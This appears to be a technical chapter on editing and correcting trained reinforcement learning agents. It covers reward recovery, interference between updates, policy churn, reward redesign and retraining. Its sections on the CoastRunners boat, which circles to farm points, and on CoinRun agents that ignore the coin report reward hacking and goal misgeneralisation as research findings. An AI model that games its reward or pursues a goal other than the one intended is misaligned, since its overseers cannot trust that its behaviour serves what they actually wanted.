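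In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the language model's responses. They treated a whole response as a single action, so there was no later value to subtract. If the training worked as intended, it made high-reward responses more likely. The researchers therefore trained a scoring network to pick out the trained model's response from a set of responses otherwise produced by the original model. They used the network's scores as the recovered reward.

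Beigi and colleagues checked the recovered reward in two ways. Its correlation with the true reward was at least 0.89 in every configuration. New models trained on the recovered reward also performed about as well as the model under study, with win rates within 2% of an even split. The correlation is more informative, but calculating it requires the true reward, which an editor who needs this method would not have. The editor could still retrain models, but any other reward that leads to the same policy would also pass that check. Beigi and colleagues accept this limit and aim only for a reward that explains the change in behaviour.

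A simpler proposal is to use a language model's own probabilities as a reward. This is the formula by Cao and colleagues with v set to zero everywhere. The reward is then highest for whatever the model already assigns the highest probability. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this weakness triviality bias and tries to correct it.

### What an editor can learn from Q

Q is most reliable for comparing actions in the same state. In the corridor, going right at x = 3 is worth 10 and going left is worth 8.1, so an edit has to shift the difference by more than 1.9 to change the action. Finding this threshold requires no knowledge of γ, the dynamics or the reward.

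If the editor has the original reward function, inversion can help locate errors. A recovered reward of 0.55 where the true reward is 1 means at least one of the values in the calculation is wrong. A match between the two rewards is weaker evidence that the values are right, as the example with states A and B shows.

Without the original reward, the same 0.55 is ambiguous. The agent may have learned correctly from a reward of 0.55, or it may have learned from a reward of 1 and overestimated the next state's value by 5%. Every Q, even a badly trained network's, is exactly right for some reward, so an editor cannot tell from Q alone whether the agent was trained on the wrong reward or learned inaccurate values.

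Using Q itself as the reward is a mistake because it counts future rewards twice. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that an agent trained this way can learn the wrong policy. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is safe to use as the reward, and in the corridor it equals the shaped reward in the table.

Even a perfectly recovered reward is calculated from the learned values, and the network does not store it anywhere that an editor could overwrite. Successor features, a design that keeps rewards apart from predictions about the future, are an exception. Changing the corridor agent's goal from x = 4 to x = 0 takes one line in the reward function but alters eight of the ten Q-values.

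## Why one change alters behaviour in many states

Suppose an editor knows that the corridor agent should go left at x = 1 and right everywhere else. The corridor network has only seven numbers, so it is easy to try changing each one alone, but no single change produces this behaviour.

| Number changed | Value that makes g(1) negative | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Output bias (0.2) | Below −0.2 | x = 2 and x = 3 switch to "left" at the same moment |
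| Output weight of h2 (0.1) | Below −0.1 | x = 0 has already switched, at about −0.067 |
| Output weight of h1 (0.1) | None | h1 is 0 at x = 1, so this weight has no effect there |
| Input weight or bias of h1 or h2 | None | g never falls below 0.2 |

The last row covers four of the seven numbers. A hidden unit's activation is never negative and both output weights are positive, so the units can only add to the output bias of 0.2. Even rewriting the whole hidden layer at once would therefore not help. A coordinated change to the three output numbers can produce the correction, but whoever computes it has to account for all five positions.

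### A gradient step at x = 1

A gradient update changes many weights together, so it might do better. To keep the arithmetic short, this example updates only the two output weights and the output bias. The derivative of g with respect to an output weight is the activation of the hidden unit it multiplies, and with respect to the bias it is always 1. At x = 1, the derivatives are 0 for the weight on h1, 2 for the weight on h2 and 1 for the bias. The update therefore leaves the weight on h1 unchanged and lowers the weight on h2 by twice as much as it lowers the bias.

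The step has to lower g(1) by 0.41 to bring it just below zero. It changes the output weight of h2 from 0.1 to −0.064 and the bias from 0.2 to 0.118.

| x | g before | Relative size of the change | g after | Action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 7 | −0.074 | left |
| 1 | 0.4 | 5 | −0.010 | left |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.154 | right |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.318 | right |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.418 | right |

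The agent now goes left at x = 0 as well. The step was meant to correct only x = 1, but g fell further at x = 0 because h2's activation is 3 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1.

### The kernel formula

Each number in the middle column comes from multiplying the derivatives at x = 1 by the matching derivatives at the other position and adding the results. The derivatives are 0, 2 and 1 at x = 1, and 0, 3 and 1 at x = 0, so the number for x = 0 is 0×0 + 2×3 + 1×1 = 7. This sum is the inner product of the two gradients, and it measures how much the two positions rely on the same weights.

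The same rule works for any network that learns by gradient steps. If an update corrects an error at state s, then at any other state u

change in output at u ≈ step size × error at s × (gradient at u · gradient at s)

The last factor is the neural tangent kernel. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derives this formula for Q-learning, where the error is the Bellman error. The formula is exact for the corridor step because g is linear in the three output numbers. When an update also changes the hidden layers, the formula is an approximation that gets worse as the step gets larger.

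Achiam and colleagues arrange the kernel as a grid with one row and one column for each state-action pair. For a table of Q-values, every entry off the diagonal is zero because each pair's value is stored separately. For a network, those entries are generally not zero, so correcting the value of one pair also changes the values of others.

Large off-diagonal entries can also destabilise training. Achiam and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which an update raises the values of actions the agent has never tried, the Bellman equation passes the inflated values on to earlier states, and the next update raises the untried actions again. They proved that learning with a fixed kernel converges if the off-diagonal entries are small enough. With γ = 0.99 and every state-action pair equally common in the data, the off-diagonal entries in each row must add up to no more than about 0.5% of the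 diagonal entry. In the corridor's row for x = 1, they add up to 12, while the diagonal entry is 5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Achiam and colleagues call it extremely restrictive, and networks that break it often learn well.

The PreQN algorithm adjusts the errors in each batch of training data to cancel the overlap between the states in that batch. It was stable on standard simulated robots without the usual stabilising tricks, but it requires a lot of computation and does not cancel overlap with states outside the batch.

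According to *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026), kernel theory normally relies on assumptions that do not hold in reinforcement learning. Both the kernel and the data change as the weights change. This is a reason to distrust predictions about a long training run, but the formula for a single small step depends only on the current gradients.

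### Why networks overlap at all

A network with no overlap between states would be as useless as a table in states the agent has never visited. The corridor step shows that overlap can both help and harm. The inner product with x = 1 is 4.8 at x = 1.1, compared with 5 at x = 1 itself, so 96% of the correction carries over to a position that the training never used. The owner probably wants this generalisation. But the inner product at x = 0 is 7, so the correction is even larger there, where the owner doesn't want it. The step changes the action at x = 0 but narrowly fails to change it at x = 1.1, where g ends at 0.006 and the agent still goes right.

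Repairing the damage at x = 0 with another gradient step undoes the original correction at x = 1. Raising g(0) from −0.074 to 0.01 also raises g(1) by 70% as much, from −0.01 to about 0.05, so the agent goes right at x = 1 again.

In 1989, the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen found this effect in a neural network. They trained it on 17 sums that involved adding 1, such as 4 + 1, until it answered them all correctly, and then trained it on sums that involved adding 2. After a single round of the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. They called this catastrophic interference. The interference did not happen when the network learned both sets together, which is why later retraining methods mix old examples with new ones.

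### Policy churn

The corridor cannot show how much interference occurs in a network of realistic size. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured it in agents learning Atari games with variants of DQN. These agents keep an older copy of their network for calculating training targets. When the copy was exactly one update behind, the researchers checked whether it and the current network gave the same action the highest value in each of a sample of states from the agent's recorded experience.

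In a typical run, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states, although it used only 32 recorded steps. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change of this size would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Over the 10 million updates of a full training run, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. Even late in training at Pong, when the score had stopped improving, each update changed the preferred action in about 5% of states.

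Schaul and colleagues then tested possible causes one by one.

| Suspected cause | Test | Effect on churn |
|---|---|---|
| Several actions do the same thing | Give the agent extra, redundant actions | Little change |
| The best two actions have nearly equal values | Use a learning rule that widens the gap | Clear fall |
| The training data keep changing | Fix the data | Little change |
| The training targets keep changing | Train on recorded returns instead | Little change |
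| Every update can affect every state | Replace deep learning with a linear function | Large fall |

"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" argues that churn requires both noisy updates and a deep network in which each update can affect all states. A network alone is not enough. In the paper's experiment, a classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits changed its label for the average image only about ten times during training.

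Churn also helps agents explore. Schaul and colleagues turned off DQN's usual random exploratory actions and found that it still learned well in many games, apparently because its constantly changing policy provided enough variety. When they also removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour, performance collapsed in most games. But an agent whose behaviour changed only about once every 1,000 learning updates kept most of the benefit, so exploration needs far less churn than DQN produces. A finished policy no longer explores, so it doesn't benefit from churn.

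A carefully computed edit might disturb fewer than 10% of states, because Schaul and colleagues measured ordinary training updates, which are noisy. A changed action is also not always worse. When a character is falling, for example, it may not matter which way the player pushes the joystick, which is how an agent's score can stay level while its preferences keep changing. Still, the result shows that an editor can't assume a small update based on a few states will leave the others unchanged.

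### How churn feeds on itself

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, showed how churn in an agent's critic leads to churn in its actor, and back again:

1. An update to the critic changes its values for states outside the training batch.
2. The actor learns from those values, so its next update moves some actions in a different direction.
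3. That update also changes the actor's choices in states outside its own batch.
4. The critic's training targets depend on what the actor would do next, so the targets shift and the cycle starts again.

The kernel formula describes the size of steps 1 and 3. Tang and Berseth point out that PPO, the method used to train the Atari policies described earlier, is also affected. PPO limits how far an update may change the probability of an action, but it checks the limit only for states in the current batch. The policy can therefore drift past the limit in other states.

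Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states at each update and adds a penalty for changes in the network's output there:

total loss = usual loss + λ × average squared change in output on the second batch

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and is not a temperature. CHAIN's penalty uses the change in the network since the previous update. Ideally it would use the change from the coming update, but the updated weights don't exist yet.

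Tang and Berseth tested CHAIN with six learning algorithms. It reduced churn and usually raised scores, most clearly with large networks. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, PPO with a network four times the usual width averaged 3,014 without CHAIN and 4,917 with it. But penalising changes in the critic helped only slightly in two popular actor-critic methods, and in a few maze tasks with fixed data the average score fell, though by amounts close to the statistical error.

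Reducing churn can help even though churn also drives exploration, because DQN produces much more churn than exploration requires and CHAIN does not remove all of it. Someone correcting a finished policy could apply a penalty like CHAIN's to states where behaviour should stay the same. This would protect those states and others that overlap with them, but would guarantee nothing about other states.

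### From a small change in value to a different outcome

Interference often changes a network's outputs only slightly. Two features of reinforcement learning can turn a slight change into a large one.

The first is the greedy choice. After the gradient step, g(1.1) is 0.006, so the agent goes right. A further fall of 0.01 would make g(1.1) negative, and the agent would go left every time. An edit is less likely to change the preferred action in states where the best action has a clear lead. If the edit moves no value by more than 0.5, it cannot change the preferred action in any state where the best action leads by more than 1.

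A soft policy changes more gradually. With a temperature of 1, the same fall of 0.01 lowers the probability of going right from 50.2% to 49.9%. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) proves a general bound on this change, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If two sets of values for the same state differ by at most Δ for any action, and the soft policies based on them both use a temperature of at least Δ/κ, then the KL divergence between the policies is at most 2κ.

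Hussing and colleagues used the result to make separate training runs of one agent produce similar behaviour. They raised the temperature wherever two critics disagreed, and across 18 simulated control tasks the policies from separate runs were up to a hundred times closer together. The theorem applies to any two sets of values, including those before and after an edit, though they did not test edits. One drawback is that a soft policy sometimes takes an action with a lower estimated value. Their agents also needed somewhat more training data.

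The closed loop also amplifies the change. In the corridor, the gradient step changed two actions out of five, but an agent that starts at x = 0 now pushes against the left-hand wall forever instead of walking to the right-hand end. It never reaches x = 1, the position the correction targeted.

The longer an episode lasts, the more likely a small edit is to affect it. If an edit changes the action in 1% of states, and an agent meets states as if at random, an episode of 100 steps has a 63% chance of including at least one changed action. The changed action may do no harm, or the agent may recover on the next step. But the action may also lead to a state that the old policy rarely visited, where the network had little training data and its output is mostly a by-product of training on other states.

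*Critical-State RL* (2026) gives a bound on the effect for language models that use tools over several turns. Training can target one selected decision, but the shared weights may change the model's other decisions too. Let D be the KL divergence between old and new behaviour at those other decisions, added up over an episode. The actual change in return then differs from the change that the selected decision alone would have caused by at most

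R_max × √(2D)

where R_max is the largest size that a return can have. If D is 0.02, which over 100 decisions is an average of only 0.0002 each, the bound is 20% of R_max. The real difference may be far smaller, but a small drift at each step is not enough to rule out a large one.

Drift can ruin a good policy, as in an experiment that Schaul and colleagues discuss. Researchers copied a good Atari policy and kept training the copy on a fixed set of data recorded from the original. The copy became unstable and sometimes collapsed, even though the data came from exactly the states that a good policy visits. The copy's own actions never produced training data, so its mistakes went uncorrected. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn is part of the explanation.

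### Weights that hardly matter and weights that matter too much

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. In the corridor, the output weight of h1 can take any value without affecting x = 0 or x = 1. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier research in which 30–50% of the weights in large language models could be removed without retraining.

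Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight can ruin a language model. Setting one of these "super weights" to zero in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights, cut its average score on seven tests from 70% to 35% and made it write gibberish. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights instead, including some larger than the super weight, lowered the average score by less than one point.

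The super weight sits in an early layer and produces an enormous activation, which later layers carry forward unchanged whatever the prompt. Removing the weight shifts the model's predictions towards common words like "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% probability, while the most likely prediction without the weight was "the", at 9%. Restoring the activation but not the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost quality, so the weight must also act in other ways.

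Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues find them by spikes in the activations, not by size.

Such influential weights may be poor places to make a correction. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of a small language model, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it to 64%. Most of the largest weights were probably not super weights in the original sense, since Yu and colleagues found at most six in any model. Still, the experiment is a reason not to choose which weights to edit by their size.

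All of these results come from language models. A policy network with a few thousand weights may have nothing like a super weight, so anyone editing the network would have to test for one.

### In what sense the effects are unpredictable

The effect of an edit is still not random. Running the network on any given input before and after the edit gives the exact difference in its output, and the kernel formula can estimate that difference without making the edit.

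Nobody can foresee an edit's effect over all the states the agent may reach. An Atari game has far too many to list, and the edit can also change which states the agent reaches, because a changed action can take it to places it never went before. A model checker can remove the uncertainty in a small enough environment. In a larger one, samples recorded from the old policy can miss states that the edited policy reaches.

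## Correcting the reward

The reward function is usually the easiest part of a training setup to read and rewrite. It may be a single line of code, and its numbers, unlike a network's weights, were all chosen by a person. If an agent behaves badly because its reward favours the bad behaviour, the natural correction is to change the reward.

Changing the reward has no immediate effect on a trained policy, because the policy network computes an action from the state without using the reward. A new reward changes behaviour only once training resumes, except in agents that use the reward to plan while they run.

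### A boat race with no finish

OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

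A simplified version shows how large a correction the reward needs. Suppose the agent can either finish at once, which pays 100 points and ends the race, or circle forever for 3 points per step. With γ = 0.99, circling is worth

3 + 3·0.99 + 3·0.99² + … = 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300

Circling for 100 steps and then finishing is worth about 227, so the best policy is never to finish. Cutting the reward for circling from 3 points per step to 2 doesn't change the best policy, because circling is still worth 200. The best policy changes only when the reward for circling falls below 1 point per step.

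Even that threshold depends on where the boat is. If the lagoon is 50 steps from the finishing line, finishing is worth only 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61, so circling has to give less than 0.61 points per step. Lowering γ is no more reliable. With γ = 0.9, circling is worth 30, so a boat at the line should finish, but finishing is worth only about 0.5 to a boat 50 steps away. A more reliable correction is to reward each target only once, although the state then has to include which targets the boat has already hit.

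The shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues implies that potential-based shaping cannot correct an agent that has already found the best policy for its reward. This shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ, as long as Φ is zero once the race has ended. If Φ is 50 at the start, the value of circling falls from 300 to 250 and the value of finishing falls from 100 to 50, so circling is still better by 200. Shaping can speed up learning, so it may help an agent that has not yet found the best policy.

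Only a reward edit that the theorem does not cover can therefore correct an optimal policy. The theorem did not cover the original fault either. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and that changed the best policy from racing to going in circles.

### Redesign by trial and error

Designers usually write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent on a small task.

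The agent in this task moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

One participant set the reward to 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. These rewards rank the four conditions sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink forever. As with the boat, a small reward that the agent can collect repeatedly outweighs the goal. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked conditions in this way, while only 30% mentioned rewards adding up over time.

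When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right policy, but when they were in opposite corners, 53% led to the wrong one. A designer who tested only the easier, adjacent layout would have approved many of the faulty rewards.

A correct reward can also work only with a particular training method. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had tried but not submitted a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them tried a reward with which DDQN, a variant of DQN, achieved about 138,000 steps without hunger over its training, but submitted one with which DDQN achieved about 1,000.

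Booth and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' scores. The rankings for discount factors (γ) of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. Someone who corrects a reward and changes the discount factor at the same time therefore can't tell which change caused the result.

These results all come from one small grid. The participants were also designing a reward from scratch, while someone correcting an agent already knows at least one behaviour that the new reward must rule out. But the participants made these errors with only four numbers to choose, and rewards for real machines often have more.

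Language models can do the rewriting instead. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions as program code, trained agents on them, and asked GPT-4 to improve the functions based on the training statistics. The resulting rewards outperformed ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The method is still trial and error, and it needs a separate measure of success to choose between candidates. If that measure were the CoastRunners score, the search would select rewards that lead to circling. A search that tests every candidate with one algorithm could also overfit to it, as the human designers did.

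### The written reward as evidence

Another approach, taken in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), is to assume that the written reward will be incomplete and treat it as evidence about what the designer intended. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt on the way to a target. The designer's reward favours short routes and penalises grass, but it leaves out lava because the designer never thought of it.

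The method works in four steps:

1. It computes how the robot would behave in the training environment if it followed the written reward.
2. For each candidate for the intended reward, it calculates how good that behaviour would be.
3. It uses the results to estimate how likely each candidate is, with the formula below and Bayes' rule.
4. It draws a sample of candidates and plans a route that does well even under the worst of them.

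The formula in the third step assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they tested them:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × intended reward earned in training)

A large β means the designer is good at choosing rewards. Computing the exact probability would require planning with every reward the designer could have written, so the researchers approximate it. One approximation treats the behaviour from the first step as if an expert had demonstrated it.

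The training environment has no lava, so candidate reward functions that give lava −10 or +10 explain the written reward equally well. The method therefore leaves the reward for lava uncertain, and a robot that plans for the worst case goes around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps in which 5% of the ground was lava. Their robot entered lava in fewer runs than one that took the written reward literally. This was true even when the robot had no lava sensor and used 50 raw measurements of the ground instead. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. In another test, one sensor read some new cells as target and the other read them as grass. Their robot went to a cell that both sensors read as target.

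This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. The method can find the intended reward only if something close to it is among the candidates, which in these experiments were all weighted sums of measured features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) instead allows any set of candidate rewards for which the Bayesian calculation is feasible. The 2017 tests involved no human designers, so they do not show how well the formula describes the mistakes people make.

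Inverse reward design would not have corrected the boat's behaviour, because it assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in training, and the boat's reward did not. Given that reward and that track, the method would treat the circling as evidence that the designer wanted circling. It is better suited to a reward that worked in the environment where the designer tested it and is then used in a new one.

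The robot in these experiments plans a new route on every map, so revising the reward estimate changes its behaviour immediately. A trained policy network would first need more training on the revised reward.

### Patching a learned reward

Some rewards are themselves neural networks, trained on demonstrations or on people's preferences. These rewards are neither short nor readable, and changing their weights to correct them causes the same interference as editing a policy. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) leaves the reward network unchanged and subtracts from its output where there is evidence of a fault.

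The reward network consists of autoencoders, which compress a state into a few numbers and then try to reconstruct it. The researchers trained them on states from expert demonstrations. A state that the network reconstructs well resembles the demonstrations and receives a high reward. But the network may also reconstruct some unwanted states well. For example, a walking robot might receive a high reward for standing still in an odd pose.

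A patch is made in four stages:

1. A search program looks for states that earn a high reward but fail an outside check. The check may be a rule, a simulation or a person's judgement.
2. If the check confirms the fault, the program places a patch at that state's position in the compressed representation. The patch has a strength and a width.
3. The program tests the patch on every state in the demonstrations. If any of them would lose reward, it narrows the patch, and if narrowing fails, it rejects the patch.
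4. A policy trains on the patched reward.

The amount that a single patch subtracts is greatest at its centre and fades with distance d:

reduction = λ × strength × exp(−d² / (2 × width²))

Here λ sets the scale, and the patched reward cannot fall below zero. With λ = 1, a strength of 0.8 and a width of 1, a reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1 at the centre, about 0.41 at distance 1 and 0.89 at distance 3. The edit to the reward is therefore almost as local as changing an entry in a table, but it affects the policy more widely because the Bellman equation propagates the change back to every state that leads to the patch.

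In the main experiment, the outside check flagged any state with a measurement outside the range seen in the demonstrations. Training used both the learned reward and the task's own reward. The table gives the policies' average task scores, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Simulated robot | Without patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 342 ± 2 | 341 ± 3 |
| Hopper | 3,540 ± 86 | 3,544 ± 76 |
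| Walker2d | 4,146 ± 877 | 4,535 ± 722 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,646 ± 657 | 11,091 ± 307 |
| Ant | 3,974 ± 1,099 | 4,816 ± 594 |

The three larger gains are all smaller than the standard deviation without patches. Malomgré and Simoens also picked the best version of the patches for each robot after seeing the results, which makes the gains look more reliable than they are. They tested five levels of strictness for the check, and all five versions scored below the unpatched reward on both Ant and HalfCheetah. One version, with up to 1,000 patches and no margin around the demonstrated range, cut Swimmer's score from 342 to 36.

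A second set of experiments directly tested whether patches remove a particular unwanted behaviour, which higher scores alone do not show. Eight simulated four-legged walkers shared narrow corridors, and the researchers wrote rules that the demonstrations did not contain, such as keeping to the right and staying a distance from others. Patches raised the share of time spent in the correct lane from 50% to 98% and cut collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per walker. The comparison agents had the same patches with their strength set to zero, so the improvement must come from the patches.

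Patches did much less when the rules conflicted with the task. In a version of Ant that rewarded forward progress, the rules limited speed, tilt and hip movement, and about 78% of the training states broke at least one of them. Patches reduced rule-breaking only from 88.4% of steps to 80.2%, although the score rose from 2.89 to 5.22. Checking the limits at every training step and removing the learned reward wherever the robot broke them cut rule-breaking to 1.9%, but the score fell to 0.20 because the robot barely moved. Most of these runs stopped about halfway through their planned training.

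The effect was weak partly because the patches covered too few rule-breaking states. In a related test on Ant, 1,063 patches noticeably lowered the reward for only 21.4% of the rule-breaking states in the demonstrations. The task's own reward also outweighed the patches. Malomgré and Simoens recommend considering a direct check instead when a computer can check the rule quickly. Patches should be more useful when each judgement needs a slow simulation or a person, but Malomgré and Simoens have not tested that case. They also did not repair a finished policy, since every policy in the experiments trained on the patched reward.

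### When the reward is already right

An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of all 100,000 training levels.

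When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what the reward was for.

Scoring an agent's bad behaviour with the written reward shows whether the reward is at fault. The boat's reward was wrong, since the boat scored higher than human players. The CoinRun agent scored badly when it ran past the coin, so its reward was right and the fault was in what it had learned.

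No edit to the reward can correct this agent while the training levels stay the same. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" yield the same reward at every step of every training level, and training depends only on rewards the agent receives. Raising the coin's value to 1,000 raises the reward for reaching the end just as much. Rewarding the agent for each step towards the coin also rewards it for moving right. A penalty for running past the coin would never apply, because in training there is nothing beyond the coin.

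Inspecting the critic would not have revealed the fault either. Langosco and colleagues compared its values for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no measurable difference. An editor who inferred the reward from these values might wrongly conclude that the designer had rewarded reaching the end.

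The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The actor had learned something different from the critic, so an editor cannot predict what the actor will do from the critic's values.

A success rate can also make the fault look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent collected 59.13% of the randomly placed coins and a baseline agent collected 55.50%. Better dodging could plausibly explain the difference. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it.

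Changing the training levels does help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more reliably, and increasing that percentage helped further. They did not change the reward function. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find them in the rest of it.

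Different tasks need different amounts of variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze, with the cheese either always in the top right corner or anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents did better with larger regions, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The training levels also have to vary in ways that separate the intended goal from the alternatives. The CoinRun levels already differed in layout, obstacles and enemies, which taught the agent to get through new levels but not to look for the coin. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. Their training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so a designer who cares which one the agent follows has to include levels that separate the two.

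*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates the choice of levels. During training, a second program keeps adjusting the levels to increase the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. An agent that always runs to the end has much higher regret on levels where the coin is somewhere else, so the program shifts training towards those levels. Choosing the levels with the lowest returns instead can fail, because it may favour levels where even a perfect player would earn little. The method reduced goal misgeneralisation, but the program can choose only from levels that its generator can produce, so someone still has to think of varying the coin's position.

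## Training the policy again

A developer can retrain a policy on a corrected reward or a better set of training levels, starting from either random weights or the existing ones.

Training from scratch discards everything the old policy learned. The developer pays for the whole training run again and gets a different policy, which may have faults that the old one lacked. The original fault also returns if its cause remains. A new CoinRun agent trained on the old levels would again run to the right-hand end. Continuing to train the old policy is usually cheaper and keeps most of the agent's skill, but traces of the fault may remain, and the agent may lose skills that the new training does not exercise.

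### OpenAI Five

Researchers at OpenAI tried both on the same problem. Their agent, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Its network had about 159 million weights and trained from June 2018 to April 2019 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). During those ten months, the game's publisher released new versions, and the researchers kept adding inputs, items and actions. Many of these changes altered the shape of the network, so the old weights no longer fitted.

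The researchers used a method they called surgery, in which they computed weights that made the new network behave like the old one and then continued training. They did this more than twenty times, about once every two weeks.

The simplest kind of surgery adds a hidden unit. In the corridor network, the new unit would get a random input weight and bias, but an output weight of 0:

h3 = max(0, 2 − x)

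g(x) = 0.1·h1 + 0.1·h2 + 0·h3 + 0.2

The preference g is the same as before at every position, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. The derivative of g with respect to the new output weight is h3's activation, which is 2 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the next update at either position can start to use the unit. If all three of the unit's numbers were 0, every derivative would be 0 and training would never change them. The weights for new inputs also start at 0, and move away from it if the input turns out to be useful.

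Some changes to the network could not preserve the agent's behaviour exactly. Berner and colleagues doubled the size of the network's memory, whose outputs feed back into its own inputs. Weights of 0 would have left the new memory units permanently identical to each other, so the researchers used random weights small enough not to lower the agent's skill noticeably. Removing an input would usually have changed the agent's behaviour, so they kept obsolete inputs and held their values constant.

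Surgery only preserves behaviour, so any improvement has to come from the training that follows, and a sudden change can do harm at that stage. In Dota 2, a player can pay to bring a dead hero back at once (buyback). A hand-written script originally made this decision for the agent. When the researchers handed the decision to the network all at once, the network was worse at it than the script. The agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its skill fell significantly. The researchers learned to introduce such changes gradually, raising the share of training games that used them from 0% to 100%, and to go back and try more slowly if the agent's rating dropped.

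Continued training can also correct a training setting. Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a γ of 0.9993, which gave it a reward horizon of about three minutes, and trained it further with higher values of γ. The agent improved more than it did with the old γ. Longer horizons produced larger improvements, with diminishing gains, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes.

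After OpenAI Five beat the world champions, the researchers trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights in the final version of the environment. The table gives computation in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Continued through more than 20 surgeries | From scratch, no surgery |
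| Time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computation | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun was better and used a fifth as much compute, but it depended on the environment and settings the researchers worked out during the first ten months. Without surgery, they would have had to restart training every time the environment changed. Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty restarts would have taken 40 months. If each had used as much compute as Rerun, the total would have been about 3,000 petaflop/s-days.

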